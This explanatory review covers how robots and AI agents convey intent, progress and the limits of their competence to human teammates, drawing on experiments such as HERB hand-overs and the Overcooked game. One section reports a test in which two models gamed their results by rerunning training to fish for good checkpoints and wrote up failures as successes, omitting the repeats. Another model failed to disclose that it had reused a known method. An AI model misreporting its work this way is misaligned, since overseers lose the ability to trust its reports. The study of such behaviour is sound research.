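Suppose a ground robot is going to inspect one of two packages. Both are 4 metres ahead, one 3 metres to the left and the other 3 metres to the right, so each is 5 metres away. Its goal is the one on the right. Driving straight towards it for 1 metre wastes no distance if the goal is the right-hand package, and 0.82 metres if the goal is the left-hand one. With equal starting probabilities, the formula gives the right-hand package a probability of 0.69. If the robot instead drives its first metre directly to the right, the probability is 0.77. The whole trip becomes 9% longer and less like what the scout would have expected, but the scout can tell sooner where the robot is going.

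If one package is directly behind the other and the robot is heading for the farther one, driving straight is efficient for either package. The probability of each therefore stays at 0.5 until the robot reaches the nearer one. Any step to the side makes the farther package more likely, so the straight path, which is the most predictable, is also the least legible.

### Tests of legible motion

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested whether people draw these conclusions. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. In each video the character reached for one of two objects that stood close together, either directly or along a path that curved away from the other object. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated on a seven-point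 scale how well it matched their drawing. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which object the character was reaching for.

On average, people rated the direct path 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. The curved path let them identify the object sooner, scoring 6.75 on a measure that rewarded early correct guesses, against 5.73 for the direct path and about 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The type of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

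HERB's direct path did not match people's expectations any better than its curved one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One expected it to move one joint at a time. Another thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object. This is a serious problem for the method, because the formula depends on *C*, and these five people did not share the same *C*. Shortest distance, which may be a reasonable guess for a dot on a screen, is a poor guess for an unfamiliar machine.

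A robot can also exaggerate too much. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, Dragan and Srinivasa made the dot stray further and further from the direct path. More exaggeration helped people recognise its goal sooner, but only up to a point. Another 90 people then watched a video that stopped halfway. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. The formula cannot represent this suspicion because it divides all the probability among the listed goals.

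*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested robot motion in teamwork rather than on video, by having 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the ingredients of the same colour. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which only reached the cup without hitting anything.

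When the cups were close together, participants took 33% less time to identify the right one with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Functional motion was by far the worst, but the experimenters had deliberately picked its least legible paths. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion. The total time for the order did not fall significantly, partly because some people who had guessed correctly were not confident enough to act on their guess and looked back at the robot to make sure.

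Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as *more* predictable than the direct one, and some called the direct motion inefficient. They seem to have decided afterwards that they had expected whatever made their work easier. In a follow-up study, 16 people watched the motions without having to guess anything, and they picked the direct one as closer to their expectations about 70% of the time. So asking team members whether an agent behaves predictably may only show whether they found it easy to work with.

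### Handing over a bottle

People also need to know *when* a robot will do something. *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs* (Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2011) describes this problem at a public event where the robot HERB served drinks. HERB picked up a bottle, turned towards a visitor and said "Please take the drink". Newcomers took the bottle 29 times. They grabbed for it too early 15 times, a member of staff had to tell them to take it 7 times, and only 7 hand-overs went smoothly. HERB held the bottle in the same position while turning and while offering it, so its posture didn't show when it was ready to let go.

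The researchers tried two remedies. *Spatial contrast* means offering the object in a pose that people don't mistake for anything else. In a survey, 50 people labelled pictures of 15 poses, and an outstretched arm was the clearest sign that the robot was handing something over. *Temporal contrast* means visibly changing from a pose that doesn't look like an offer to one that does. For example, the robot can carry the bottle close to its body and extend its arm only after it stops.

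They then tested every combination of the two with 24 people. Half watched the robot approach, and half did a computer task that required constant attention. Each person received eight bottles, and the analysis used only the last four to reduce the effect of unfamiliarity. Temporal contrast significantly reduced the time people spent holding the bottle before the robot released it. Spatial contrast had no significant effect on how long either the person or the robot waited.

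The errors explain why. When the robot drove up with its arm already stretched out, the arm correctly signalled a handover but did so too early, and 9 of the 24 people tried to take the bottle too soon. Some kept hold of it while the robot was still moving, and pulled again once it had stopped. Three people made the same mistake when the robot used neither kind of contrast, and nobody did when it used temporal contrast.

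Cakmak and colleagues do not think their experiment was a fair test of spatial contrast, because they had told participants to take the bottle and HERB did nothing else, so there was no other intent to confuse with a handover. A distinctive pose might matter more with a robot that sometimes carries things past people or just shows things to them. The finding about timing is more useful for the scout. If the drone turns towards a building well before it leaves, the scout may take cover too early or learn to ignore the turn.

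### What to convey, when and by which channel

Motion is only one way to show intent, and it is useless if the drone is out of sight. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, offer designers a way to lay out the alternatives. They classify each message by three choices:

- *What to convey*: the agent's present state, its reasoning, or its expectations about the future. These levels follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.
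- *When*: whether the message concerns an immediate action, the next few steps or the overall strategy. Messages about an immediate action have to arrive as it is about to happen, whereas those about strategy can wait for a quiet moment.
- *By which channel*: sight, hearing or touch.

In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a robot helps a factory worker drill. The two have to line up their tools and then move together. When the robot has nearly finished lining up, a device on the worker's body vibrates to signal that the robot is ready for the next phase. They classify this as a message about the robot's understanding of the joint task, which concerns the next few steps and is conveyed by touch. Vibration works in a noisy workshop, doesn't require the worker to look away from the drill and doesn't disturb anyone else.

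The same choices would suit the scout, who may be watching a doorway and unable to hear much. A vibration could signal that the drone is about to leave its post, but not which building it will search or how long it will be gone. The scout would need to know that already or get it by radio.

Li and colleagues support their scheme with scenarios instead of a user study. The scheme is most useful as a checklist for finding options a product ignores, for instance if it shows every message on a screen. They also expect combinations that work in one field to work in others, such as simple sounds used first in a warehouse and then in a hospital. That suggestion is bolder, and one reason to doubt it is that hospital wards are already full of alarms.

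### Reading a person's intent from actions

An agent also has to anticipate what its human partners will do. One method is inverse planning, which works backward from what someone has done to the goal that would make it sensible. Dragan and her colleagues' robot models the person watching it as making this calculation, whereas here the robot makes it while watching a person.

Suppose a ground robot is about to move a package. The scout is either going to take cover behind a wall or coming closer for a better look. The robot has no reason to favour one goal over the other, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. The scout steps to the left. The robot's model of the scout estimates that someone seeking cover would take this step with a probability of 0.8, and someone wanting a better look with a probability of 0.3. These two numbers don't have to add up to 1, because they concern the same step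 under different goals. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the scout is taking cover is

*(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73*

If the next step is equally strong evidence, the probability rises to 0.88. The prior also matters. If the robot had initially assigned only a 0.2 probability to the scout taking cover, perhaps because this scout rarely does, the first step would have raised it only to 0.40.

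How sure the robot needs to be depends on what could go wrong. A probability of 0.73 might be enough for it to turn its camera towards the wall, but not to move a package that may explode, since there is still more than a one-in-four chance that the scout is walking towards the package. Before moving it, the robot should wait for the scout to take another step, or ask.

The method assumes that people act more or less rationally, usually choosing actions that serve their goals without undue effort or other drawbacks. Most versions allow for some mistakes by treating inefficient actions as unlikely instead of impossible. But a scout who takes a bad route out of exhaustion, or walks towards a package without having seen it, can still mislead the robot. The robot also needs to know what the scout considers a drawback. If it accounts only for distance, it will misinterpret a scout who takes a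 longer route to stay in the shade of a wall.

The robot also needs a list of possible goals that includes the scout's actual one. If the scout is going to help an injured civilian, but the robot considers only that the scout might be taking cover or getting a closer look, it may grow more certain of a wrong answer.

### When preferences change during the task

A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's preferences from a series of their decisions. According to Lyons and colleagues, most work on it assumes that the agent can study the whole series afterwards, that its purpose is to imitate the person, and that the person's preferences stay the same. None of these assumptions fits a team in the middle of a mission. The scout may care most about speed at first, then about safety once someone reports gunmen.

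Suppose the robot in the example above ignores this possibility and sees five steps in a row that each favour taking cover by 8 to 3. It is now more than 99% sure that the scout means to take cover. If the scout's goal then changes, and each new step favours the other goal just as strongly, five such steps only bring the robot back to 50%. It needs a sixth before it considers the new goal more likely. The more consistently the scout has behaved, the longer the robot will take to notice a change.

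One remedy is to have the robot's model allow for changes of goal. If the robot assumes a 10% chance that the scout switches goals between one step and the next, it is only 93% sure of the scout's original goal after the first five steps, but after the switch it needs just two steps to consider the new goal more likely. But it will also react more readily to a stray step that means nothing. A designer has to choose an assumed rate of change that suits the mission, and the robot may need a higher one as soon as it hears about the gunmen.

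Lyons and colleagues describe what they call the first algorithm to infer changing preferences in real time. Even a fast method like this has to wait until the scout acts differently. If the scout says "I'm coming over to look", the robot can have this information before the scout takes a step.

### How well language models read and report intent

Language models have an obvious advantage with spoken remarks of this kind. They can use an instruction, a complaint or half a sentence over the radio, all of which are hard to represent in a model of paths and costs. They also do well on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.

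Those results do not show that a model can follow a partner's intent through a whole mission. In their 2026 review, Mirsky and colleagues report that performance on these tests still depends on how the task is worded, and that success on them does not establish reliable social reasoning over a long interaction. A test usually consists of a self-contained question about a short story, whereas a scout's intent has to be inferred from an hour of remarks and movements, some of them out of date. The agent has to keep track of whose intent it has inferred, what the evidence was and whether it still holds, and it could give a convincing answer without having done so.

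An agent that says it is sure what the scout wants may be no better at telling its correct interpretations from its mistakes, in which case it won't know when to ask. Memory of past sessions can help, but Lou and colleagues note that an agent that anticipates what people want may shape its work around inferred preferences that nobody has stated. If the scout always wanted the north side searched first on earlier missions, the drone may start there today without saying why.

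A model's account of its own intent may also be inaccurate. Conventional planning software stores its next action as an entry in a plan, which a display can show directly. A language model instead writes a description of what it will do and why. Mirsky and colleagues cite evidence that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out can omit factors that influenced its answer. They add that explanations do not consistently improve the joint performance of people and AI, and that a fluent explanation can lead people to accept a recommendation without showing them what it was based on.

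This matters because people use a teammate's reasons to predict what would change its plans. Suppose the drone reports that it will search the middle building because a radio signal came from there. If the signal stops, the scout will expect the drone to stay on guard. But if the model actually chose that building because the instructions mentioned it first, the drone will leave anyway and the scout will be exposed.

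The announced action and the stated reason in such a report need different checks. The scout can compare the announced action with what the drone does next, and a designer can make the announcement more reliable by generating it from the command that the software is about to carry out, not from the model's description. If the agent replans a moment later, it has to send a correction. Observation alone can't confirm the stated reason. An engineer would have to change one factor at a time in a simulator, such as by switching off the signal, and see whether the drone's choice changes as its explanation implies.

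Language models and inverse planning could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a model could propose explanations for unfamiliar behaviour, such as the injured civilian missing from the robot's list of goals. Inverse planning could then weigh each explanation against the scout's movements, and the result could go into the explicit record of goals and intentions that they recommend. The explanations would still need checking. They want researchers to test such systems over time and with different partners, measuring whether agents anticipate people better, ask for clarification when they should and recover after a misunderstanding.

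## Progress reports and the timing of messages

A scout who knows where a robot is going still needs to know whether it will finish before the convoy arrives. Progress is the distance left to the goal compared with the distance that should be left by now under the plan. If the robot reports "I have searched 600 metres", the scout can't work out either distance without already knowing how long the road is and where the robot should be.

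A progress report given as a percentage can mislead. Suppose a ground robot has to search 1,000 metres of road before a convoy arrives in 25 minutes. The first 600 metres are open tarmac, which the robot searches in 10 minutes before reporting that it is 60% done. If the scout assumes that the rest will go at the same speed, they will expect the robot to finish after about 17 minutes, 8 minutes before the convoy arrives. But parked cars and heaps of rubbish line the last 400 metres, where the robot can search only 20 metres a minute. The whole search will therefore take 30 minutes, ending 5 minutes after the convoy arrives. When the robot reported that it was 60% done, it had used only a third of the time it needed.

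Comparing the robot's progress with its plan helps only if the plan allows for the hard part. If the plan assumed a steady 40 metres a minute, the robot would appear to be 200 metres ahead when it sent its report. The remaining work can also grow. A robot that finds a package 900 metres along the road has ten more minutes of work, so the percentage it reports as complete should fall. A more useful report would be "600 metres searched, 400 to go, about 20 minutes, which is 5 more than we have."

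The uneven abilities of language-model agents make this problem worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. A checklist of engineering steps would have shown both projects as nearly complete. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

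Partial scores need the same caution. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models scored 65% on average. Yet Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up whether AI could do these jobs as "not yet". Fixing an article that meets two-thirds of the criteria may take far more than a third of the work of writing it.

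### Common ground and how it goes out of date

Sending an accurate report doesn't guarantee that the other person has taken it in. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) studied how people make sure of this in conversation, which they compare to a piano duet. The players must agree on the piece and keep adjusting to each other's tempo and volume. They need common ground to do this, and must update it moment by moment.

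On their account, adding something to common ground takes two steps. One person presents it, and the other gives evidence of having understood. Until then, the listener may have missed the message, misheard it, or heard it correctly but misunderstood it. An automatic receipt from the scout's radio rules out none of these, because it shows only that the message reached the device.

People accept several kinds of evidence that a listener has understood. The listener can say "uh huh", keep paying attention, or simply do what should come next, such as answering the question. The last two need no acknowledgement, so people avoid the endless chain of confirmations that mutual belief seems to require. If the scout says "check the blue van" and the robot turns to the van, neither has to say anything more. They need only believe that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes.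 A casual remark may need just a nod, but when someone reads out part of a book's identification number in one of Clark and Brennan's examples, the listener repeats it back.

The medium affects how much evidence a sender has that a message was understood. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, two people arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. The first email alone doesn't make the plan common ground, and the sender may telephone if no reply comes.

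Common ground can also decay after both sides establish it. Suppose the robot and the scout agree at minute 10 that the robot will finish its stretch by minute 20. At minute 12 one of the robot's tracks jams, and it slows to half speed behind a building. The scout still expects it at minute 20 and believes that the robot's estimate hasn't changed. The second belief is more harmful because it gives the scout no reason to ask. If nobody programmed the robot to report a slow track, the scout will take its silence to mean that all is well.

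Teammates connected only by radio have to report problems that they would both see if they were working side by side. A designer can make silence more informative by having each report include the time of the next one. If the robot's next update is due by minute 15 and none arrives, the scout knows to check. The robot may likewise be relying on an old report that the scout is behind a wall.

### Pushing and pulling information

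In team research, *pushing* information means sending it before anyone asks, and *pulling* means requesting it. Lyons and colleagues cite studies of human teams in which the best performers asked fewer questions and still got everything they needed. Teams generally did better when their members volunteered information.

Pulling takes at least two messages, and it works only if someone realises there is something to ask about. The scout who doesn't know about the jammed track can't pull that information in time. Pushing avoids this but demands more of the sender, who must know what the other person is doing, what they will need for it and when.

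*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) tested whether a program could do this. In the simulation, a three-member team flies a drone and photographs targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls the drone's course, height and speed, and the photographer operates the camera. For each target, the navigator should first tell the pilot about it. The pilot and the photographer then agree on height and speed, and finally the photographer tells the others whether the picture was good. They communicate by text chat, and a late message can mean a missed picture.

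Thirty teams each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. In every team the navigator and the photographer were volunteers, but there were three kinds of pilot, with ten teams for each:

- In *synthetic* teams, the pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking.
- In *control* teams, the pilot was another inexperienced volunteer.
- In *experimenter* teams, the pilot was a trained researcher who followed a script for giving and requesting information at the right time.

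| Average result | Synthetic | Control | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of coordination (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The synthetic teams' overall score was not significantly different from that of the control teams, but they took longer to take a good photo of each target and sent the least information without being asked. Experimenter teams did best on every measure. When the researchers introduced a surprise, such as a new target, the odds that an experimenter team would deal with it were about four times those of a control team, while the synthetic teams did no better than the control teams. Lyons and colleagues also cite *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir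 and colleagues, 2018), which found that synthetic teammates were slower to respond to changes.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the synthetic teams asked for information more than they volunteered it. Their counts are less clear about the asking. Control teams' questions about each other's status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, as one would expect of people learning to anticipate each other. Synthetic teams' questions started at only 5.5 and ended at 5.8. Synthetic teams repeated their requests more often, but they asked fewer questions than the other teams throughout. The evidence is firmer that they volunteered little and did not improve with practice.

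*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, likewise attributes poor coordination in such teams to synthetic agents' lack of anticipation. But the experiment can't show how much of the experimenter teams' lead came from well-timed messages, because their pilots also flew better. The synthetic pilot also had trouble with free phrasing, so the volunteers had to write to it from a template, and in four missions it stopped responding. A current language model would handle the phrasing far better, but it would still have to work out what the photographer will need next.

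People may also talk differently to a teammate they believe to be a machine. In an earlier experiment with 20 all-human teams, Cooke and colleagues told half of the navigators and photographers that their pilot was synthetic. These participants liked the pilot more and reported a lighter workload by the last mission. They also sent 696 suggestions, against 511 in the other teams. The researchers read this as a wish to control the automation, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. When asked later, 90% of these participants said they had suspected the pilot was human, but that figure is doubtful because the question could have given them the idea.

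### What a message costs

Having agents volunteer everything would not solve the problem. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, a 2026 article, warns that indiscriminate disclosure by an agent can add to the pilot's workload. Clark and Brennan explain that people in conversation try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a message until the other person has accepted it, so the sender's effort alone is a poor measure of the work a message takes. An agent can write a page in seconds, but someone then has to read it, work out what matters and perhaps reply.

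The drawbacks of sending a message also depend on the moment. STEAM's software pilots weighed them against the harm of staying silent, but for a person they can change from one second to the next. If the scout is running across open ground, news that a robot is two minutes late can wait until the scout reaches cover, but a warning about a gunman has to come immediately. Waiting is also risky, because the scout may tell the convoy to keep coming in the meantime. Lyons and colleagues consider the timing of information as important to a team as its content, and list deciding when to interrupt a person as an unsolved technical problem.

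*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an agent chooses badly. More than 20 teams at a large technology company gave an agent access to their chats and documents and let it act unprompted. It sent over 11,000 responses in five months. The Google researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. They chose both enthusiasts and critics, so the interviews show what kinds of trouble arose but not how common each was.

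In one team, the agent compared several documents, mistook the differences between versions for errors and left many comments. The next morning, the notifications distracted developers from their work. The agent treated every file as current, so it also quoted old or speculative notes as if the team had settled on them. Elsewhere it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It interrupted a lively discussion to suggest a meeting, which can make people feel awkward about having to turn down a colleague. When someone mentioned that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to it before its maker was ready to show anyone.

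One user described a "bystander effect" in the team chat. When someone asked for help, the agent would respond without solving the problem, and colleagues who saw the response would assume somebody was dealing with it and say nothing. The agent's emoji reactions caused similar confusion, because people on that team used them to show that they had seen a message or taken care of something. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the agent was giving evidence of acceptance when nobody had accepted the request, which can leave a team worse informed than if the agent had sent nothing.

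Some unprompted messages were welcome. The agent persuaded two people who were dominating a channel of 1,500 to move to a side thread. It also privately told a user that their work had drifted from the team's plan, which is the kind of gap a progress report should reveal. Qadri and colleagues observe that the agent could detect simple patterns, such as the number of messages in an exchange, but could not reliably tell a healthy debate from a quarrel.

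They recommend that an agent start with little freedom to act unprompted and gain more as it proves reliable. They have not tested this in a controlled comparison, but some teams had already begun to do it, for example by limiting the agent to low-stakes tasks within their own chat. A team would also need to know whether its corrections to the agent had worked. One user told the agent to respond less often and it agreed, but the user couldn't see whether or where it had stored the instruction.

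### Matching the agent's speed to people's

An agent can also act at a different speed from the people it works with. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested this in 2026 with Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and try to deliver as many onion soups as possible. In the first study, 91 people each played 20 rounds with an AI that made a decision on every frame of the game. In the second, 85 people played with the same AI, slowed so that the gaps between its actions matched those of human players. The researchers compared both groups with 62 pairs of people and with pairs of AIs.

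With the AI at full speed, mixed teams scored by far the lowest, at 13% of the best unmixed teams' score. The people did more of every job than the AI. With the slower AI, mixed teams reached 75%, and the partners divided the work more clearly. The AI did more of its work putting onions in the pot, while the people concentrated on plating the soup.

The rise from 13% to 75% exaggerates the improvement. Slowing the AI also slowed the all-AI teams, which had set the standard in the first study, so the two percentages have different baselines. Even at matching speeds, the mixed teams scored significantly lower than both the all-human and the all-AI teams. Roessling and colleagues also point out that the AI had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did, so its training had not prepared it for a slow human. Training it with partners of many speeds might work better than slowing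 it down.

The experiment concerned actions, but an agent that acts much faster than people can read has a similar problem with its messages. By the time the scout reads that a robot is starting on the second package, the robot may have moved on to the third. The robot can send fewer messages that cover longer periods, or wait for the scout when the scout's decision matters.

### Whether to believe a progress report

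A well-timed report can still be wrong. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as if they had succeeded.

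When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Because results vary by chance, even a useless method will eventually produce a good result if it is run enough times. A robot could mislead the scout in the same way. If its sensor misses an explosive in one scan out of five, and it scans a live package five times, there is a 67% chance that at least one scan will miss the explosive, assuming the scans are independent. If the robot reported only that scan, the report would describe the scan accurately, but the scout could be killed by relying on it.

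Both models recognised in their working notes that repeating the runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating them "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for only some measurements, while Sol's left them out. Both models also described in detail mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

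They also note that the write-ups made no directly false claims about the methods' novelty and usefulness. The problem was what the models left out, so someone who checked each sentence might have found nothing wrong. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method but did not disclose this.

This is one research task with a handful of models, so it does not show how often agents misreport routine work. An agent that writes its own account of an open-ended task has much more scope to embellish than a robot that reports its position from a satellite signal, especially if the agent's score depends on appearing to succeed. The researchers had to check every result, which used up some of the time that delegating the work was supposed to save.

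A designer can reduce the checking by taking as much of the report as possible from the system's logs instead of the agent's prose. Logs can record the distance covered, the tests run and the number of attempts, including failures. The team can also agree in advance which measurement will count, so that the agent cannot choose the most flattering one afterwards. But logs are better evidence of work done than of work remaining. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, accurate logs would have shown that the engineering was finished, and someone with research experience would still have had to judge that the questions were no closer to an answer.

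## Competency boundaries: where each member's ability ends

The scout can see from an honest progress report how much of the road a robot has searched, but not whether the robot can search the rest. That depends on the robot's competency boundary. A person's or robot's competency boundary is the set of conditions beyond which teammates can no longer expect them to do a task to the required standard.

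A competency boundary makes sense only for a given task and standard. In heavy rain, a ground robot might find nine suitcases out of ten but only half of the packages the size of a shoebox. Heavy rain is then within the robot's boundary for suitcases if the scout can accept missing one in ten, but not if the scout can accept missing only one in a thousand. Hardware matters too, since the same search program will do worse behind a muddy lens. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats competency as depending on the agent, the task, the context and the desired outcome, so nobody can judge it from the software alone.

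### Reliability, confidence, design conditions and permission

An agent's average reliability is a poor guide to where its ability ends. Suppose two robots each judge 90 packages out of 100 correctly. The first makes its ten mistakes at random, while the second makes all ten in fog, which covers the road a tenth of the time. The scout can ask a disposal crew to check a package, but this is slow. With the second robot, the scout can catch every mistake by sending the crew to only the ten packages in fog. With the first, ten checks would catch only one mistake on average, and the crew would have to check all 100 packages to be sure of catching all ten.

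Repeated scans can correct random mistakes. If the first robot scans every package three times and goes by the majority, its accuracy rises to 97%, provided the scans are independent. Rescanning doesn't help the second robot, which would misjudge the same package in fog all three times. The second robot is also more dangerous to a scout who doesn't know about the fog, because it gets every package wrong on a foggy morning.

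A harder case is a robot that misjudges packages whenever its processor overheats. Its failures look random to a scout who can't see the temperature. A boundary is only useful to teammates who can observe the conditions that define it. Here, showing the temperature on the scout's screen would be enough to make the failures predictable.

Confidence in one answer is also different from competency. A robot that has never seen fog may be 95% sure that a grey shape is a rock, and be wrong. Low confidence is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the task. Suppose half of all packages of a certain type are live, but they all look the same from the outside. A robot that gives such a package a 50% chance of being live has no confidence in either answer. This type is beyond the robot's boundary if it has to say which packages are live, but it is doing its job perfectly if it only has to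 give the scout accurate odds.

Engineers of self-driving vehicles also specify an operational design domain, which *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines as the part of the operating environment in which they designed the system to work safely. A competency boundary describes what the system can actually do. This can easily differ from what the designers intended when the system learns from examples, because engineers often choose machine learning when they can't write a full specification. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits set for a whole system don't always match the limits of the data used to train its learned parts. For example, a company might approve a drone for dry roads in daylight after training it on pictures taken in summer. A dry road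 under a low winter sun meets both conditions, but the drone may miss packages in the glare.

Permission is separate from ability. A robot may be able to disarm a package but not be allowed to, and a drone may be allowed to fly in wind that will blow it off course. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) represents permission separately in an "autonomy profile", which lists how much independence the agent is allowed for each action in each situation. The agent's planner never exceeds the profile, however capable the agent is.

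Refusals by language models are difficult to classify. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models a set of elementary questions. In 1.6% of attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer because the provider's safety system blocked it. The researchers counted these refusals as failures, which is fair from the user's point of view because the work didn't get done. But a refusal has a different remedy from a lack of ability. Someone with authority can lift a restriction, but permission won't give a robot an ability it lacks, such as seeing through fog.

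### How people learn an AI's error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people learn where an AI fails. They call the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong its error boundary. Workers recruited online played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

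With these payments, if Marvin is right 90% of the time, a worker who always accepts its answer earns an average of 2 cents per object, while one who knows exactly when it fails earns 3.6 cents.

In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One worker soon learned to override it on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. After learning about the blue ones, the worker accepted Marvin's answer on another small red circle and lost again. The worker eventually realised that colour didn't matter, and made most of their mistakes before round 45.

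Bansal and colleagues assigned 25 workers to each version of the game. Workers scored higher when one combination of features described Marvin's errors ("red and square") than when two did ("red and square, or small and circular"). They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, which meant more possible rules to consider.

Workers struggled most when Marvin made errors on both sides of the boundary. They still improved with practice when it failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, a worker who knew the rule could have chosen correctly about 85% of the time, but the actual workers stayed close to 50% and hardly improved.

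The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, and the rest found out immediately whether each choice was right. A scout who wrongly trusts a robot may not discover the mistake until the convoy arrives. Even so, the results support Bansal and colleagues' advice to developers to sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few researchers have compared different patterns of AI error.

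### Where people expect current systems to fail

Language models have a much more ragged boundary than Marvin. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that tested the same skill in almost the same way, and each model attempted every question six times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of single attempts right. When a group counted only if the model got all four questions right four times each, its score fell to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

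The researchers chose questions that made at least one model fail, so these figures overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four questions, it usually failed just one and answered the other three correctly every time. A teammate who has seen a model succeed at three similar jobs therefore has little assurance about the fourth. The models also often gave no warning when they were wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

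People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to these failures. In the same research, people did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the hardest tasks for the models but among the easiest for people. Across 19 categories of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Choosing questions that models failed may have exaggerated this reversal.

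People rely on their own sense of difficulty to predict what an AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT 3.5 would do on school mathematics problems. The participants expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, but its accuracy had no relation to human difficulty.

In another of their experiments, participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or the AI and saw how each choice turned out. People got 78% of the easy problems right and the AI got 66%, but on the hard problems people got 23% and the AI 66%. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain "black box". With the humanlike AI, 55% split the work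 correctly, compared with 73% with the black box. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but an agent presented as a comrade could mislead a scout in the same way.

A more recent paper, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), complicates this account. In its experiment, 577 people saw an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new task, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. There was no statistically significant difference between bids after errors on simple diagrams and bids after errors on complex ones.

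Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with a strange pattern of errors if it is easy to notice. Calculators, for example, are nothing like people, but everyone knows what they can do. Both patterns in this experiment were fairly obvious because the errors all fell at one end of the scale. Language models' errors are rarely grouped so clearly.

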